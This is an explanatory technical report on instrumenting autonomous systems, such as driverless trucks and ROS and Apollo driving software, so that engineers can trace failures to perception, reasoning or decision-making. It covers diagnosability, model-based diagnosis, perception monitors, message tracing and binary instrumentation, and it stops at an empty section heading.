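# Instrumenting autonomous systems to trace failures to perception, reasoning or decision-making

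## Why outward behaviour does not show which function failed

An autonomous system, such as a self-driving truck, a drone or a software agent, takes in information about its surroundings, works out what is going on and chooses its own actions without step-by-step human instruction. When it does the wrong thing, engineers need to know where inside the system the mistake began so that they can repair it. They find out through instrumentation, which is hardware or software that measures and records the system's internal states while it runs. US defence documents use the term "cognitive instrumentation" when the measurements cover perceiving, reasoning and deciding. Haugh, Sparrow and Tate (2018), in *The Status of Test, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation (TEV&V) of Autonomous Systems*, define the term as any measurement of internal states in the software modules that make a system autonomous,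 and compare it to measuring temperature, voltage or torque in a hardware test.

### Functions, faults and failures

*Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems* (Tate and Sparrow, 2018) divides an autonomous system's work into three functions, adapted from John Boyd's observe-orient-decide-act loop for human behaviour. Perception turns sensor output into statements about the world, such as "pedestrian, 40 m ahead". Reasoning draws conclusions from those statements, including forecasts of what other people and vehicles will do. Decision, which Tate and Sparrow call "selection", generates possible actions and chooses one, so it includes planning. All three functions read and update a world model, which stores the system's information about its surroundings and itself.

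The terms "failure", "error" and "fault" come from the older field of dependable computing. A failure is wrong outward behaviour, such as a collision or an unnecessary stop. A fault is the defect inside the system that causes it, and an error is the wrong internal state between the two, which may or may not lead to a failure. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. This wording matters for diagnosis because instruments show only states, and someone must infer the fault from them.

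A function's output can also be wrong only because its input was wrong. Such an output is called a propagated error. For example, if perception passes a wrong statement to reasoning, the forecast is wrong even though reasoning has no defect.

The functions are not always separate. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, acknowledge that some AI techniques, and often people, do not perceive, reason and select in distinct steps. Even a separate perception function makes many small decisions, such as whether a sensor reading indicates an object. Driving software is also divided into modules, separately built components whose inputs and outputs engineers can record, and these do not correspond exactly to the functions. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *MoDitector*, use perception, prediction, planning and control modules,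 where prediction is part of reasoning and control only carries out the plan. Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, include localisation among the four key modules and leave out prediction.

Some failures cannot be attributed to any function. Sparrow and colleagues describe a vehicle that brakes poorly on ice because its world model does not include temperature or recent weather. Everything in the model may be true, and every function may use it properly, but the model is incomplete.

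### One collision, three causes

Suppose a driverless truck is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a pedestrian walks into its lane and stops there. The truck takes 0.5 s to react, during which it covers 7.5 m, and then brakes at 5 m/s², which takes another 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m, so it needs 30 m to stop. It begins to react when she is 25 m away, 5 m too late, and is still moving at about 7 m/s when it hits her.

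Three different faults would produce exactly this collision:

| | Late detection | Wrong forecast | Threshold too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception, with her 50 m away | Nothing in the lane | Pedestrian, 50 m ahead | Pedestrian, 50 m ahead |
| Reasoning | Lane stays clear | She walks on and leaves the lane | Collision probability 0.6 |
| Decision | Keep speed | Keep speed | Keep speed, because braking requires 0.9 |
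| What changes at 25 m | Truck first detects her | Forecast now has her staying | Probability passes 0.9 |
| Function with the fault | Perception | Reasoning | Decision |

A bystander or roadside camera would record the same behaviour whichever function failed. Looking for wrong outputs inside the truck is not enough either. When detection is late, all three functions produce wrong outputs at 50 m, but the clear-lane forecast and the choice to keep speed are wrong because of the late detection. An engineer who rewrote the forecasting software on that evidence would be changing software that already works.

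The forecast of 0.6 is correct if a truck that kept its speed would hit the pedestrian in about six out of ten such encounters. Braking is worthwhile whenever the probability of a collision times its harm exceeds the probability of no collision times the harm of an unneeded stop. A threshold of 0.9 therefore makes sense only if an unneeded stop is nine times as bad as hitting someone. The high threshold is a fault in the decision function, and changing that one number may repair it. The same change would not help the truck that detects her late, because before 25 m it has no pedestrian to assign a probability to.

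*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, that shows the same ambiguity. A car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake. The fault was in prediction, though from outside the planner would look overcautious. A filter had discarded valid, high-confidence predicted paths for nearby vehicles. The software then chose one of the remaining paths, on which the vehicle ahead might have obstructed the overtaking manoeuvre, so staying behind was reasonable given that forecast.

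Failures in driving systems are also hard to trace because the system and its surroundings form a closed loop, which Shaw and colleagues regard as a key challenge in debugging. A single test drive calls each module hundreds or thousands of times, and each output alters what the sensors pick up next. The wrong output that started a failure may occur long before anything visible happens. There is little research on the problem. After a search that returned 6,641 results, Shaw and colleagues found only 15 papers from the decade to February 2025 that dealt with debugging driving systems as opposed to testing them.

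### Why more testing does not settle the matter

Running the truck again under varied conditions may not reveal which function failed, because each change tends to affect several functions at once. If the collision does not happen in daylight, perception may have been at fault. But better light may also show which way the pedestrian is facing, and so improve the forecast. The number of tests also grows quickly as more conditions are varied.

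Sparrow and colleagues made the general case in IDA Paper P-9116, a June 2018 paper on decision-making from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a US nonprofit that runs federally funded research centres. They start from the number of states an autonomous system can be in. Current inputs, memory contents, mission contexts and possible actions combine into far too many cases to test.

A large number of possible inputs would not by itself make adequate testing impossible. Tate and Sparrow compare the problem with testing a car tyre, where nobody can try every combination of surface, temperature, moisture and curve. Tyre engineers manage because they know which conditions matter, have a physical theory of how they interact, and can expect performance to vary smoothly between the points they test. Design of experiments, a branch of statistics, provides methods for choosing those points well.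 Tate and Sparrow expect engineers testing autonomous systems to lack at least some of these advantages. The engineers do not know which inputs will matter, and a small change in input may produce a large change in behaviour.

Random sampling does not solve the problem, because estimating a failure rate from a sample of situations requires knowing how often each kind of situation will arise in use. Sparrow and colleagues judge that these frequencies are likely to be unknown, even when no adversary is looking for cases the system handles badly. They conclude that mission results and "black box" tests cannot establish that a system decides dependably, and that testers must look inside the functions themselves.

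This argument applies more directly to certifying a system than to repairing one. A team investigating a collision does not need to sample anything, but it must work out which of several possible explanations is correct. Haugh and colleagues address this problem in the September paper, IDA Paper P-9292, which lists the instrumentation of machine thinking as the first of ten testing challenges. They warn that without access to internal states, diagnosis will be "slow at best and impossible at worst". They support this warning with argument rather than measured repair times, but the truck example gives some reason to accept it.

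IDA's own illustration is a radar that helps a human operator to spot threats on the ground. The radar measures movement by the Doppler effect, and a cueing system draws the operator's attention to anything important. Suppose the operator keeps missing one type of threat. Sparrow and colleagues list five possible reasons:

- The radar does not detect the threat.
- Perception does not classify it correctly.
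- Reasoning produces the conclusion that this target needs no cue.
- Selection picks the wrong way of alerting the operator.
- The operator overlooks a perfectly good cue.

Several of these explanations may hold at once. The list is wider than the truck's because it includes the sensor, in the first entry, and a person, in the last. Only the other three entries concern the autonomous functions. Until the engineers know which entry applies, they cannot usefully ask whether the cause is a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm or bad training data. When the paper appeared, investigators were still examining the fatal crash of an Uber test car earlier that year, and the paper could only list possible explanations.

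Diagnosis also has to establish whether a repair is possible. Sparrow and colleagues sort shortfalls into those that users must endure, those that engineers can lessen only by making something else worse, and those that a better design or implementation would fix. The same radar can have all three. Fast-moving targets stand out from a still background, so if the radar misses them, the implementation has a fault that can be fixed. With slow targets, wind and stray reflections cause false alarms. Raising the detection threshold removes some of these but also makes the radar miss some real targets. A stationary target may look just like an object in the background, in which case no design within the limits on size, weight and power can distinguish it.

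The difference is easy to miss after an accident, because a system can fail while working as its designers intended. Sparrow and colleagues cite Tesla cars that ran into stationary fire engines. The cars' radar gave many false alarms for stationary objects, so the driver-assistance system ignored those returns and relied on the driver to watch for real obstacles. On that account, a search for a coding error would have found nothing, because the collisions resulted from a design trade-off. The IDA researchers acknowledge that even telling this difference will be hard for many autonomous systems. Radar engineers have a theory of which targets are easy or hard, but no equivalent exists for autonomy in general.

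### Errors that never reach the road

Often no failure is visible at all, because one function masks another's error. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues give the simplest case in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness* (2020), where perception misses a pedestrian entirely but the navigation software happens to have chosen a route that does not hit her. Avižienis and colleagues explain more generally why errors stay inside a system. Redundancy, planned or accidental, may compensate for the error, the system may never need the incorrect state, or new data may overwrite that state before it is used. They also warn that deliberate masking can conceal a gradual loss of the redundancy it depends on. For example, a truck with two sensors may drive normally for months after one of them has stopped working.

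Simulations show that a module can be wrong much of the time without an outside observer noticing. Wang and colleagues took 100 ordinary runs of Pylot, a modular driving system, and added random noise to the output of one module at a time. Moderate noise changed detected objects' outlines by up to 20%, predicted positions by up to 0.5 m, or planned positions by up to 0.2 m. On average, no more than 17% of the runs then failed, whichever module they disturbed. With extreme noise, between 19% and 45% failed. These rates do not apply to actual defects, because a real fault tends to cause errors in the same direction every time and is probably more disruptive than random noise.

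How clearly a fault shows in a system's behaviour depends on the situation. *FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) reports tests in which driving software ran on real embedded hardware in a simulated world while testers deliberately dropped camera frames. With 10% of frames missing, a modular system still completed 94% of its runs when following another vehicle, but only 55% when overtaking. A test programme made up mostly of vehicle following would have missed a camera fault that leaves nearly half of overtaking runs incomplete.

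When a system fails, several modules have often gone wrong together. Wang and colleagues also ran two existing tools that search for collisions in simulation, and checked each module's output before impact. With one tool, 47 of 98 collisions did not trace to errors in a single module; with the other, 190 of 265 did not. Some of the errors in such a collision may be harmless, and others may result from a module compensating for a fault elsewhere. Zheng and colleagues therefore separate the source fault from its propagated effects, from compensatory responses by other modules, and from anomalies that merely occurred at the same time.

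Engineers can introduce masking unintentionally. Suppose the truck's forecasts are always too low, and the team lowers the braking threshold until the truck stops for pedestrians as it should. The threshold is now wrong too, but the two faults cancel. If a colleague later corrects the forecasts, the truck will start braking for people who are in no danger, and the correction will appear to be at fault.

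A correct result is therefore weak evidence if nobody knows how the system reached it. Tate (2019), in *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, argues that testers should want the right behaviour for the right reasons, because the reasons carry over to untested situations. At 10 m/s, the truck that detects pedestrians only at 25 m needs 5 m to react and 10 m to brake, so it stops with 10 m to spare every time. A hundred such trials would look like proof of sound pedestrian detection, yet at 15 m/s the same truck would hit the pedestrian. Recording the distance at which the truck first detected the pedestrian would have exposed the fault in the first trial.

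## Choosing which internal states to expose

A record of when the truck first detected the pedestrian would have exposed one fault, but nobody knows in advance which function the next failure will involve. Engineers therefore choose several points between the sensor and the brake and record the system's state at each. A wrong state means the fault is at that point or earlier, while a correct state usually means the cause of that failure is further along.

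### Measurement points from sensor to command

The first state to record on the path is sensor output, at the point where perception receives it, because other software may drop, delay or wrongly timestamp a perfect camera image. If the pedestrian is clearly visible in the images that reached perception, the camera and its connections worked, and the late detection began in perception. If she is missing from those images, changing the detection software won't help.

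Engineers should record every change to the world model, with the time and the module responsible, because a snapshot once a second can miss an object that appears and vanishes between snapshots. A log of changes also shows whether the truck never detected a pedestrian or detected her and then deleted her from the model. The log should include the truck's estimate of its own position, since a two-metre error could place her on the pavement even if the camera had detected her. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2023) describes how Apollo's separate detectors for camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar each produce a list of obstacles, which a fusion module merges to fill the world model. Recording only the merged list would not show which detector missed her, or whether the fusion module discarded a correct detection.

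A wrong forecast from a correct world model points to a reasoning failure. To trace it, engineers need all the predicted paths with their probabilities, not only the path the planner used. In the Apollo bug described earlier, a filter discarded valid predictions. A recording made only after the filter would have contained a poor forecast with no explanation for it. Comparing it with a recording made before the filter would have shown that the filter had removed the valid predictions.

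For the decision function, the most informative record is the list of candidate actions with their scores. If braking is not on the list, the software never generated it. If braking is there with a poor score, engineers need the parts of the score as well as the total. Suppose the truck scores each action by its expected harm and picks the lowest. It assigns a harm of 1 to a collision and 9 to an unneeded stop, so it brakes only when the probability of a collision exceeds 0.9. With a collision probability of 0.6, keeping speed scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and braking scores 0.4 × 9 = 3.6. The totals show only that braking scored worse. The parts show that the forecast was sensible and that the fault is in the scoring, which absurdly treats an unneeded stop as nine times as harmful as a collision.

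The chosen action should be the candidate with the best score. If it is not, something changed the choice after scoring, such as a safety override or the software that settles conflicts between behaviours. The last state on the path is the command sent to the brakes. If the choice was right but the command was wrong, the fault is probably in the control module. If the command was right and the truck still did not slow down, the cause may be the brakes or a road surface that the world model did not include.

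These records are of little use unless the team also knows which versions of the software, trained models and configuration files were running. The 0.9 threshold may be set in a configuration file that differs from truck to truck, and retraining can change a detector without changing its code. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) considers systems that receive updates weekly or even daily. With updates that frequent, a team that has not recorded the version may be unable to rebuild the software that failed.

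### Checking that the points can tell faults apart

Engineers can test a choice of measurement points on paper before they build anything. They list suspected faults down one side of a table and possible checks along the top, then see whether any two faults would give the same results. *Which Buildings Are Artificial Intelligence-Ready?* (2026) applies this idea to building controls. It compares the kinds of data a building provides with a list of candidate causes to determine, before anyone chooses a diagnostic algorithm, which causes the data can distinguish.

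Suppose the forecasting fault in the truck's table is that the software assumes a pedestrian is still walking until it has tracked her for about 1.7 s. At 15 m/s the truck covers about 25 m in that time, so a truck that detects her at 50 m corrects its forecast only at 25 m.

| Fault | Truck stops in time | Pedestrian in world model at 50 m | Forecast at 50 m gives a realistic chance of collision | Forecasts reasonable given the world model |
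|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late detection | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Wrong forecast | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Threshold too high | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Late detection and wrong forecast | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the faults, because the truck fails to stop in every row. A detection check and a forecast check at 50 m can distinguish the three single faults, but they cannot distinguish late detection from late detection combined with a wrong forecast. A team that relied on them might repair the detector and leave the forecasting fault in place, so the truck could still hit a pedestrian.

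The last column resolves this by checking each forecast against what the truck had perceived instead of what the pedestrian did. At 50 m, the truck with late detection has an empty lane in its world model, so forecasting a clear lane is reasonable. At 25 m, it detects the pedestrian standing still and correctly forecasts that she will stay. A truck with both faults also detects her at 25 m, but forecasts that she will walk on, and it reaches her at full speed 1.7 s later. This check can use the existing measurement points, but the world-model and forecast records must have matching times.

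*Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records* (2026) warns that a design able to isolate single faults can fail when several occur together and engineers have only partial information about which were present. In the truck, all four checks would miss the combination of late detection and a high threshold. By the time the pedestrian appears at 25 m, the collision probability has already reached 0.9, so the truck brakes at once, just as it would with a sensible threshold. A fifth check, on whether the action was right given the forecast, would pass too. The bad threshold is in the configuration file, but nothing in the run gives engineers a reason to look there. To expose it, they would have to give the decision function an early detection, as the substitution tests described later do.

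Whether measurements can separate two faults depends partly on what the system was doing at the time. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* (2025) accounts for this by defining diagnosability in noisy systems relative to the commands the system received, the length of the record, the level of noise and the list of possible faults.

### Diagnosability and the smallest explanation

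The table tests a property called diagnosability. Let S(A) be the set of all result patterns that a set of faults A can produce. It may contain several patterns because a check can be unreliable. Antonante and colleagues call a system κ-diagnosable if its test results always identify every active fault when at most κ faults are active. This holds exactly when S(A₁) and S(A₂) share no pattern for any two different fault sets A₁ and A₂, each with at most κ faults. If we count only the truck's three faults, the first three checks make it 1-diagnosable. The last column separates one more pair, but the truck is still not 2-diagnosable, because late detection gives the same results with or without a high threshold.

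Diagnosability concerns what the results could establish. Model-based diagnosis is the classic method for the separate task of working back from actual results to a fault. Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* and Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams's *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* both set it out in 1987. Both papers begin with a model of how each component behaves when it works. A program uses the model to predict the instrument readings, and each wrong prediction yields a conflict, which is a set of components that cannot all be working. A diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict. Reiter kept only the minimal diagnoses, in which removing any component would leave some conflict unexplained.

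For the truck, the collision alone gives the conflict {perception, reasoning, decision}, which has three minimal diagnoses, one for each function. A world model that lacks the pedestrian at 50 m adds the conflict {perception}. Perception alone now accounts for both conflicts, so it is the only minimal diagnosis. If the forecast is also unreasonable given the recorded world model, that adds the conflict {reasoning}, and the minimal diagnosis becomes {perception, reasoning}. This last conflict contains only reasoning because the program can predict the forecast from the recorded world model without assuming that perception worked.

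De Kleer and Williams also gave a rule for choosing the next measurement. They assigned a probability to each diagnosis, measured the uncertainty as entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, and chose the measurement expected to leave the least uncertainty. Suppose the engineers give perception a 0.5 probability of being at fault and the other two functions 0.25 each. The uncertainty is then 1.5 bits. Checking the world model at 50 m would leave 0.5 bits on average, and checking the forecast at 50 m would leave about 0.69, so they should check the world model first.

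In May 1999, NASA tried model-based diagnosis in space with Livingstone, a program in the experimental Remote Agent control system aboard the Deep Space 1 probe. Livingstone compared sensor readings with a model of the spacecraft's components and inferred the state of each one. Controllers simulated several faults, including a thruster that would not fire, and Remote Agent diagnosed and worked around them.

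Engineers can model a thruster valve because it has a few possible states and well-understood physics. They have no comparable model of a neural network that detects pedestrians, since nothing simpler than another detector can predict what it should output for a given image. Preferring small diagnoses also doesn't guarantee a correct one, because an explanation can be the best by the chosen measure and still not identify the real fault (*When Are Aggregate Agent Traces Diagnosable?*, 2026). For example, a truck with late detection and a high threshold would get the diagnosis {perception}, which is minimal and consistent with every check but leaves out the threshold.

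### Perception modules that test one another

One alternative to modelling correct behaviour is to compare modules whose outputs should agree. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) adapts a 1967 method for finding faulty processors in a multiprocessor computer. Its monitor, PerSyS, represents the perception system as a graph in which an arrow from one module to another means that the first tests the second. A working module gives correct verdicts, but a faulty one may give any verdict.

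A module can run four kinds of tests. It can check that its input is within a plausible range, that two sensors report the same obstacles, or that a fused estimate fits its input data. It can also compare outputs over time, since neither the car nor the objects around it can change position instantly.

With n modules, the system is κ-diagnosable if and only if it meets three conditions:

- κ is at most (n − 1)/2, so working modules always outnumber faulty ones.
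- At least κ other modules test each module.
- For every whole number p from 0 to κ − 1, every group of n − 2κ + p modules tests more than p modules outside the group.

The second condition is needed because, if only κ − 1 modules test the camera detector, all of them could be faulty, and their verdicts would then be the same whether or not the camera detector worked. The third condition prevents large groups of modules from testing only each other.

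Apollo's camera, lidar, radar and fusion outputs count as four modules, so the system can be at most 1-diagnosable. Antonante and colleagues raised its diagnosability to 2 by joining the graphs from two consecutive moments and adding tests between them. The gain is smaller for lasting faults, because each node in the joined graph is a single execution of a module. A camera fault that persists through both moments therefore counts as two faults.

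A driving-simulator test of PerSyS used a scene modelled on a 2020 crash in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. Apollo failed to detect the truck in 70% of the runs that included one, leading to 14 collisions. Depending on weather, light and traffic, between 92% and 100% of the monitor's high-severity alarms came before a collision that an emergency stop could have prevented, with about four seconds' warning on average. The computation took less than 5 ms.

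When the researchers corrupted the GPS signal for a fraction of a second, PerSyS always detected a fault, but it correctly identified the faulty modules in only 46% of cases when it used tests over time, and in none when it used a single moment. They attribute this to the bad signal also corrupting the fused position estimate, which made two faults in a 1-diagnosable graph. By this report's definitions, the error in the position estimate may have been only a propagated error. PerSyS has no separate category for propagated errors, so one bad input can reach the limit on how many faults it can reliably identify.

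The 2023 study went further by allowing for unreliable tests. Antonante and colleagues fitted Apollo's obstacle detection with 18 tests, three for each pair of outputs, which separately compare the number, positions and types of obstacles. If a test always fails when either output is wrong, the system is 5-diagnosable. If a test may pass when everything it covers is wrong, as when two detectors miss the same pedestrian, the figure falls to 3. If a test may pass whenever anything is wrong, which is the easiest kind of test to build, the figure falls to 0 and the guarantee disappears.

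Without a guarantee, performance has to be measured. The most accurate method learned how often each test missed a fault or raised a false alarm, then inferred the most likely combination of faults. It correctly classified 93% of the possible faults as present or absent. For modules alone the figure was 83%, slightly below the 86% for a simple rule that attributes the fault to whichever sensor the designer considers less reliable. Splitting the samples at random left some training and test samples only 0.3 s apart, which probably inflated the learned methods' scores. Modules were also labelled faulty whenever their output was wrong, so a fusion module that correctly merged bad detections would count as faulty. The 83% therefore measures how well the method finds wrong outputs, which is easier than finding where an error began.

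A further simulation, in which a deer crossed the road, showed the main weakness of comparing modules. The radar detected the deer but the camera did not, so the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 s before the collision. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. Because the lidar and camera both missed it, their outputs agreed, and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Agreement between modules is evidence of correctness only when they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Outside perception, there may be no second module to compare, because a truck with three kinds of sensor may well have only one forecaster and one planner.

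### How many measurements are enough

Haugh and colleagues observe that a complete description of a system's state will usually be too complex to understand, while too small a selection will not explain the system's behaviour. They recommend looking for a "minimal sufficient set" of measurements. In their example, a printout of the weights in layer 17 of a neural network that recognises cats is accurate, but it does not show that the network relies on ears and colouring.

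They give no procedure for finding the set, but later work suggests some. Antonante and colleagues start with a few tests that together cover as many faults as possible, and add another only if it increases diagnosability. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) starts from the requirement that the system violated. Each component has a contract, which states what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Engineers trace the violated requirement back through the contracts to learn which internal conditions they must monitor in the next test to identify the faulty component. This also keeps them from chasing the many unrelated errors that a log may contain.

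The exposed states only need to distinguish faults that call for different decisions. *Identifiability of degradation severities from condition-monitoring records* treats a record as sufficient for a decision if every explanation that fits the record leads to the same decision. For example, if the team would restore last week's version of the truck's detector for either of two bugs, it can do so before finding out which one occurred. It still needs to tell a detector fault from a forecasting fault, because different people repair the detector and the forecasting software.

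A set of internal states chosen to diagnose a list of faults is sufficient only for the faults on that list. Antonante and colleagues suggest adding an "unknown failure mode" for each module, which at least keeps the method from forcing an unfamiliar fault into a familiar category. Haugh and colleagues point out that if a system reports its own reasons, engineers still need measurements of its internal states to verify the reporting software.

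### Building access into the design and the contract

The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, published in September 2025, calls cognitive instrumentation "an emerging solution". It recommends embedding tools in the system to capture data during testing and operation, and using software to display the system's internal state and mark where it is uncertain. It also advises testers to vary the surroundings deliberately and observe how the internal states change.

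The guidebook acknowledges that instrumentation complicates testing, requires specialised engineering and can produce more data than a team can handle, a problem covered in the next section. For some AI components, it may not make the behaviour understandable at all. The guidebook lists software or standards for many other methods, but its tools and resources entry for cognitive instrumentation states that "resources are lacking" and refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI. Seven years after Haugh and colleagues' paper, the department had no ready-made tools to recommend for the instrumentation it described.

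Access to internal states is much easier to provide at the design stage. If the planner computes scores for ten candidate actions and passes on only the winner, a recorder cannot capture the other nine unless someone changes the planner and tests it again. The Department of Defense therefore favours open architectures, in which modules connect through government-owned interfaces with "built-in hooks" for instruments. US law already requires a modular open approach, and standard interfaces would let testers reuse the same tools on different systems. But interfaces expose only the data that passes through them. The guidebook warns that modules can develop hidden dependencies on each other, which obscure the root cause when a failure spreads.

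Vendors also have reasons to keep internal states private. According to the guidebook, testers should expect some vendors to claim that key data are proprietary and others to use their own formats and labels. A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), says that expanded diagnostic information, including instrumentation of the decision algorithms, will be available only if the contract requires it. Permanent instruments also add weight and use space and power, so the buyer has to decide early whether to keep them in the finished vehicle or use them only for testing.

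To help buyers judge what access is worth, the Department of Defense suggests inviting bids with different levels of data sharing. Testers can then estimate how much time and money each level would save. If the contract promises only "diagnostic data", a truck supplier could deliver just the chosen action and the brake command, and the buyer couldn't tell a wrong forecast from a bad threshold. A more useful clause would name the measurement points, require the rejected candidate actions and the components of their scores, and give the buyer the right to read them.

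## Recording internal states without disturbing the system

Engineers may have a contractual right to read the measurement points, but they still have to copy the internal states from a moving truck. The recorder usually shares processors and network links with the software it observes, so it can slow that software down and change what it does. Engineers tend to start with the data that modules already send each other, because copying it requires no change to the modules.

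### Copying the messages between modules

ROS 2, an open-source set of libraries for robot software, connects modules through publish and subscribe. As Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) explain in *ros2_tracing*, each module publishes messages of a fixed type on named topics and subscribes to the topics it needs. Apollo's equivalent, Cyber RT, works in much the same way but calls topics "channels". In the truck, the detector might publish a list of obstacles ten times a second. The forecaster subscribes to that list and publishes predicted paths, and the planner subscribes to both.

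A recorder subscribes to messages as other components do and writes each one to disk with its arrival time. Engineers can later republish the messages for a replay. ROS has rosbag for this, and Apollo has cyber_recorder.

Rosbag can record only what modules send as messages, so it misses the actions the planner rejected and their scores unless the team programs the planner to publish them. Every extra message takes processor time and memory.

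A message in the recording may also never have reached the module that needed it. ROS 2 resends lost messages on "reliable" connections but not on "best effort" ones. Each subscriber also has its own queue, which discards messages when it is full. If the forecaster's queue overflows and the recorder's does not, the recording will contain an obstacle list that the forecaster never processed. If only the recorder's queue overflows, the recording can lack a list that the forecaster did process.

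A module does not use everything it receives. Bédard and colleagues examined a simulated driving workload in which one module subscribed to six topics, kept only the latest message from each, and was due to run every 100 ms. Once, 107.8 ms passed between runs. A recording of the messages alone would have shown that the output was late, but not why. Bédard and colleagues had also recorded operating system events, which showed that the module had waited 9.9 ms for a processor while other programs competed for it.

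### Tracing inside the communication software

They obtained that result by tracing, which places small recording instructions called tracepoints inside the communication software. Their tool, ros2_tracing, has tracepoints where ROS 2 publishes a message, where a subscriber takes it, and where the subscriber's code starts and finishes handling it. If the detector publishes an obstacle list that the forecaster never takes, the trace contains a publication with no matching receipt. To keep the records small, the tool stores details such as topic names once at start-up and then writes only a short identifier.

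To measure how much tracing slows messages, Bédard and colleagues sent messages between two programs at 16 combinations of size and rate. They ran each combination for an hour with tracing off and an hour with every tracepoint on. Tracing added 0.0033 ms per message on average, and half of the measurements fell between 0.0010 and 0.0056 ms. If information passes through four messages between the truck's camera and its brakes, tracing would delay braking by about 0.013 ms, in which time the truck moves 0.2 mm.

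The test machine was running little else, and the researchers had turned off power-saving features that make timing vary. They warn that the overhead could add up on a very busy system. In that case, engineers can trace only some of the programs or use about half of the tracepoints.

The standard tracepoints record when a module ran but not the values it calculated, so the truck with the 0.9 braking threshold would produce a normal trace. A custom tracepoint in the planner's scoring code would capture the score of every candidate action. Adding one usually requires the source code, which outside testers often do not have.

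### Instrumenting a program without its source code

Testers who have only the compiled program can use dynamic binary instrumentation, which inserts measuring code among the program's machine instructions while it runs. *Using Dynamic Binary Instrumentation to Detect Failures in Robotics Software* (Katz, Timperley and Le Goues, 2022) presents a tool of this kind called SignalSeer. It reduces a run to 26 numbers, such as how many instructions the program executed, how often it wrote to memory, and the highest and lowest addresses it used. A machine-learning classifier then learns which combinations of these numbers accompany errors.

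The researchers illustrate the idea with a bug they planted in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. One command wrote data past the end of its allotted memory. Nothing looked wrong until a different command read the corrupted data. The unusual memory writes happened at the start, so counting them could in principle reveal the problem before the vehicle misbehaved.

For the main experiment, the researchers made many versions of ArduPilot, each with one small change to its code, and flew them in simulation. Of 1,778 runs, 120 went wrong. The classifier caught 90% of the bad runs, and 99% of its alarms were correct. When they trained it on the previous release of ArduPilot, it still caught 82%.

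The share of alarms that are correct would be much lower in ordinary use. Katz and colleagues duplicated bad runs until half of the data came from bad runs. With that mix, 99% of alarms were correct, which means the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.9% of good runs. If only one run in 100 were bad, it would raise about as many false alarms as true ones.

The classifier also did badly before a run had ended. Its accuracy was between 50% and 58% at nearly every intermediate checkpoint, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suspect this was partly because they compared runs after equal numbers of instructions, which removed the variation in one of the most informative signals.

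SignalSeer produces one result for the whole program, so it cannot show whether perception, reasoning or decision-making failed. It also does not use the values that the program calculates. In the 2020 paper, Katz and colleagues tested an earlier version of the method on two simulated robots. It detected every safety violation in a research robot's route planner but only half of those on Fetch, a commercial warehouse robot. They thought one reason was that it could not detect faults that appear only in the data, such as exceeding a speed limit. The truck's high threshold is this kind of fault, because the planner runs its normal instructions with a bad number. Binary instrumentation is therefore more useful for choosing which runs to investigate than for explaining them.

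### When measuring creates or hides a fault

SignalSeer made a simple Linux command take 186 times as long but did not measurably lengthen ArduPilot's missions. Katz and colleagues explain that robot software spends much of its time waiting for sensors, motors or other modules, and the measuring code can run during those waits. A perception computer that is busy nearly all the time would have less idle time for this. An unchanged mission time also doesn't prove that every step ran on time, since a vehicle can react late several times and still arrive on schedule.

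Small changes in timing matter when the result depends on which of two modules finishes first. Suppose the truck's planner reads the world model every 100 ms, and the detector adds the pedestrian 1 ms after a reading. The planner cannot respond to her until the next reading, 99 ms later, by which time the truck has travelled another 1.5 m. If recording delays the planner by 2 ms, the reading comes after the update, and the planner can respond without waiting for the next one. Engineers would then find the fault in trucks on the road but not in the instrumented one. Recording can also create the fault, by slowing a detector that would otherwise have finished just in time.

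Bédard and colleagues cite a real case of this sensitivity, in which a mobile robot avoided obstacles inconsistently because nothing synchronised its sensor processing with its motion control. The size of the effect depended on how the operating system scheduled the two.

Engineers can find out how much delay a system tolerates by adding delay to its messages. Katz and colleagues did this in simulation with Husky, a wheeled robot, by routing a topic through an extra module that held each message for a fixed time. On one mission, the unmodified robot passed within 1.2 m of its waypoints on average. When they delayed the messages that report the robot's own movement, the average rose to 6.8 m, and it was almost the same for a delay of 4 ms as for a full second. This suggests that the rerouting, rather than the length of the delay, caused most of the increase. Runs through the extra module with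 no added delay would have shown whether it did.

To test whether a recorder disturbs the system, engineers should run one scenario many times with the recorder off and many times with it on, then compare the failure rates and the average and slowest response times. They need many runs because a robot's performance varies even when nothing has changed. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 10% to 20%, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about 200 runs in each condition.

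If the recorder affects the system's timing, the team can leave it running in every truck it sells so that test and road vehicles have the same timing. Removing the recorder later would require new tests.

### Putting the records on one clock

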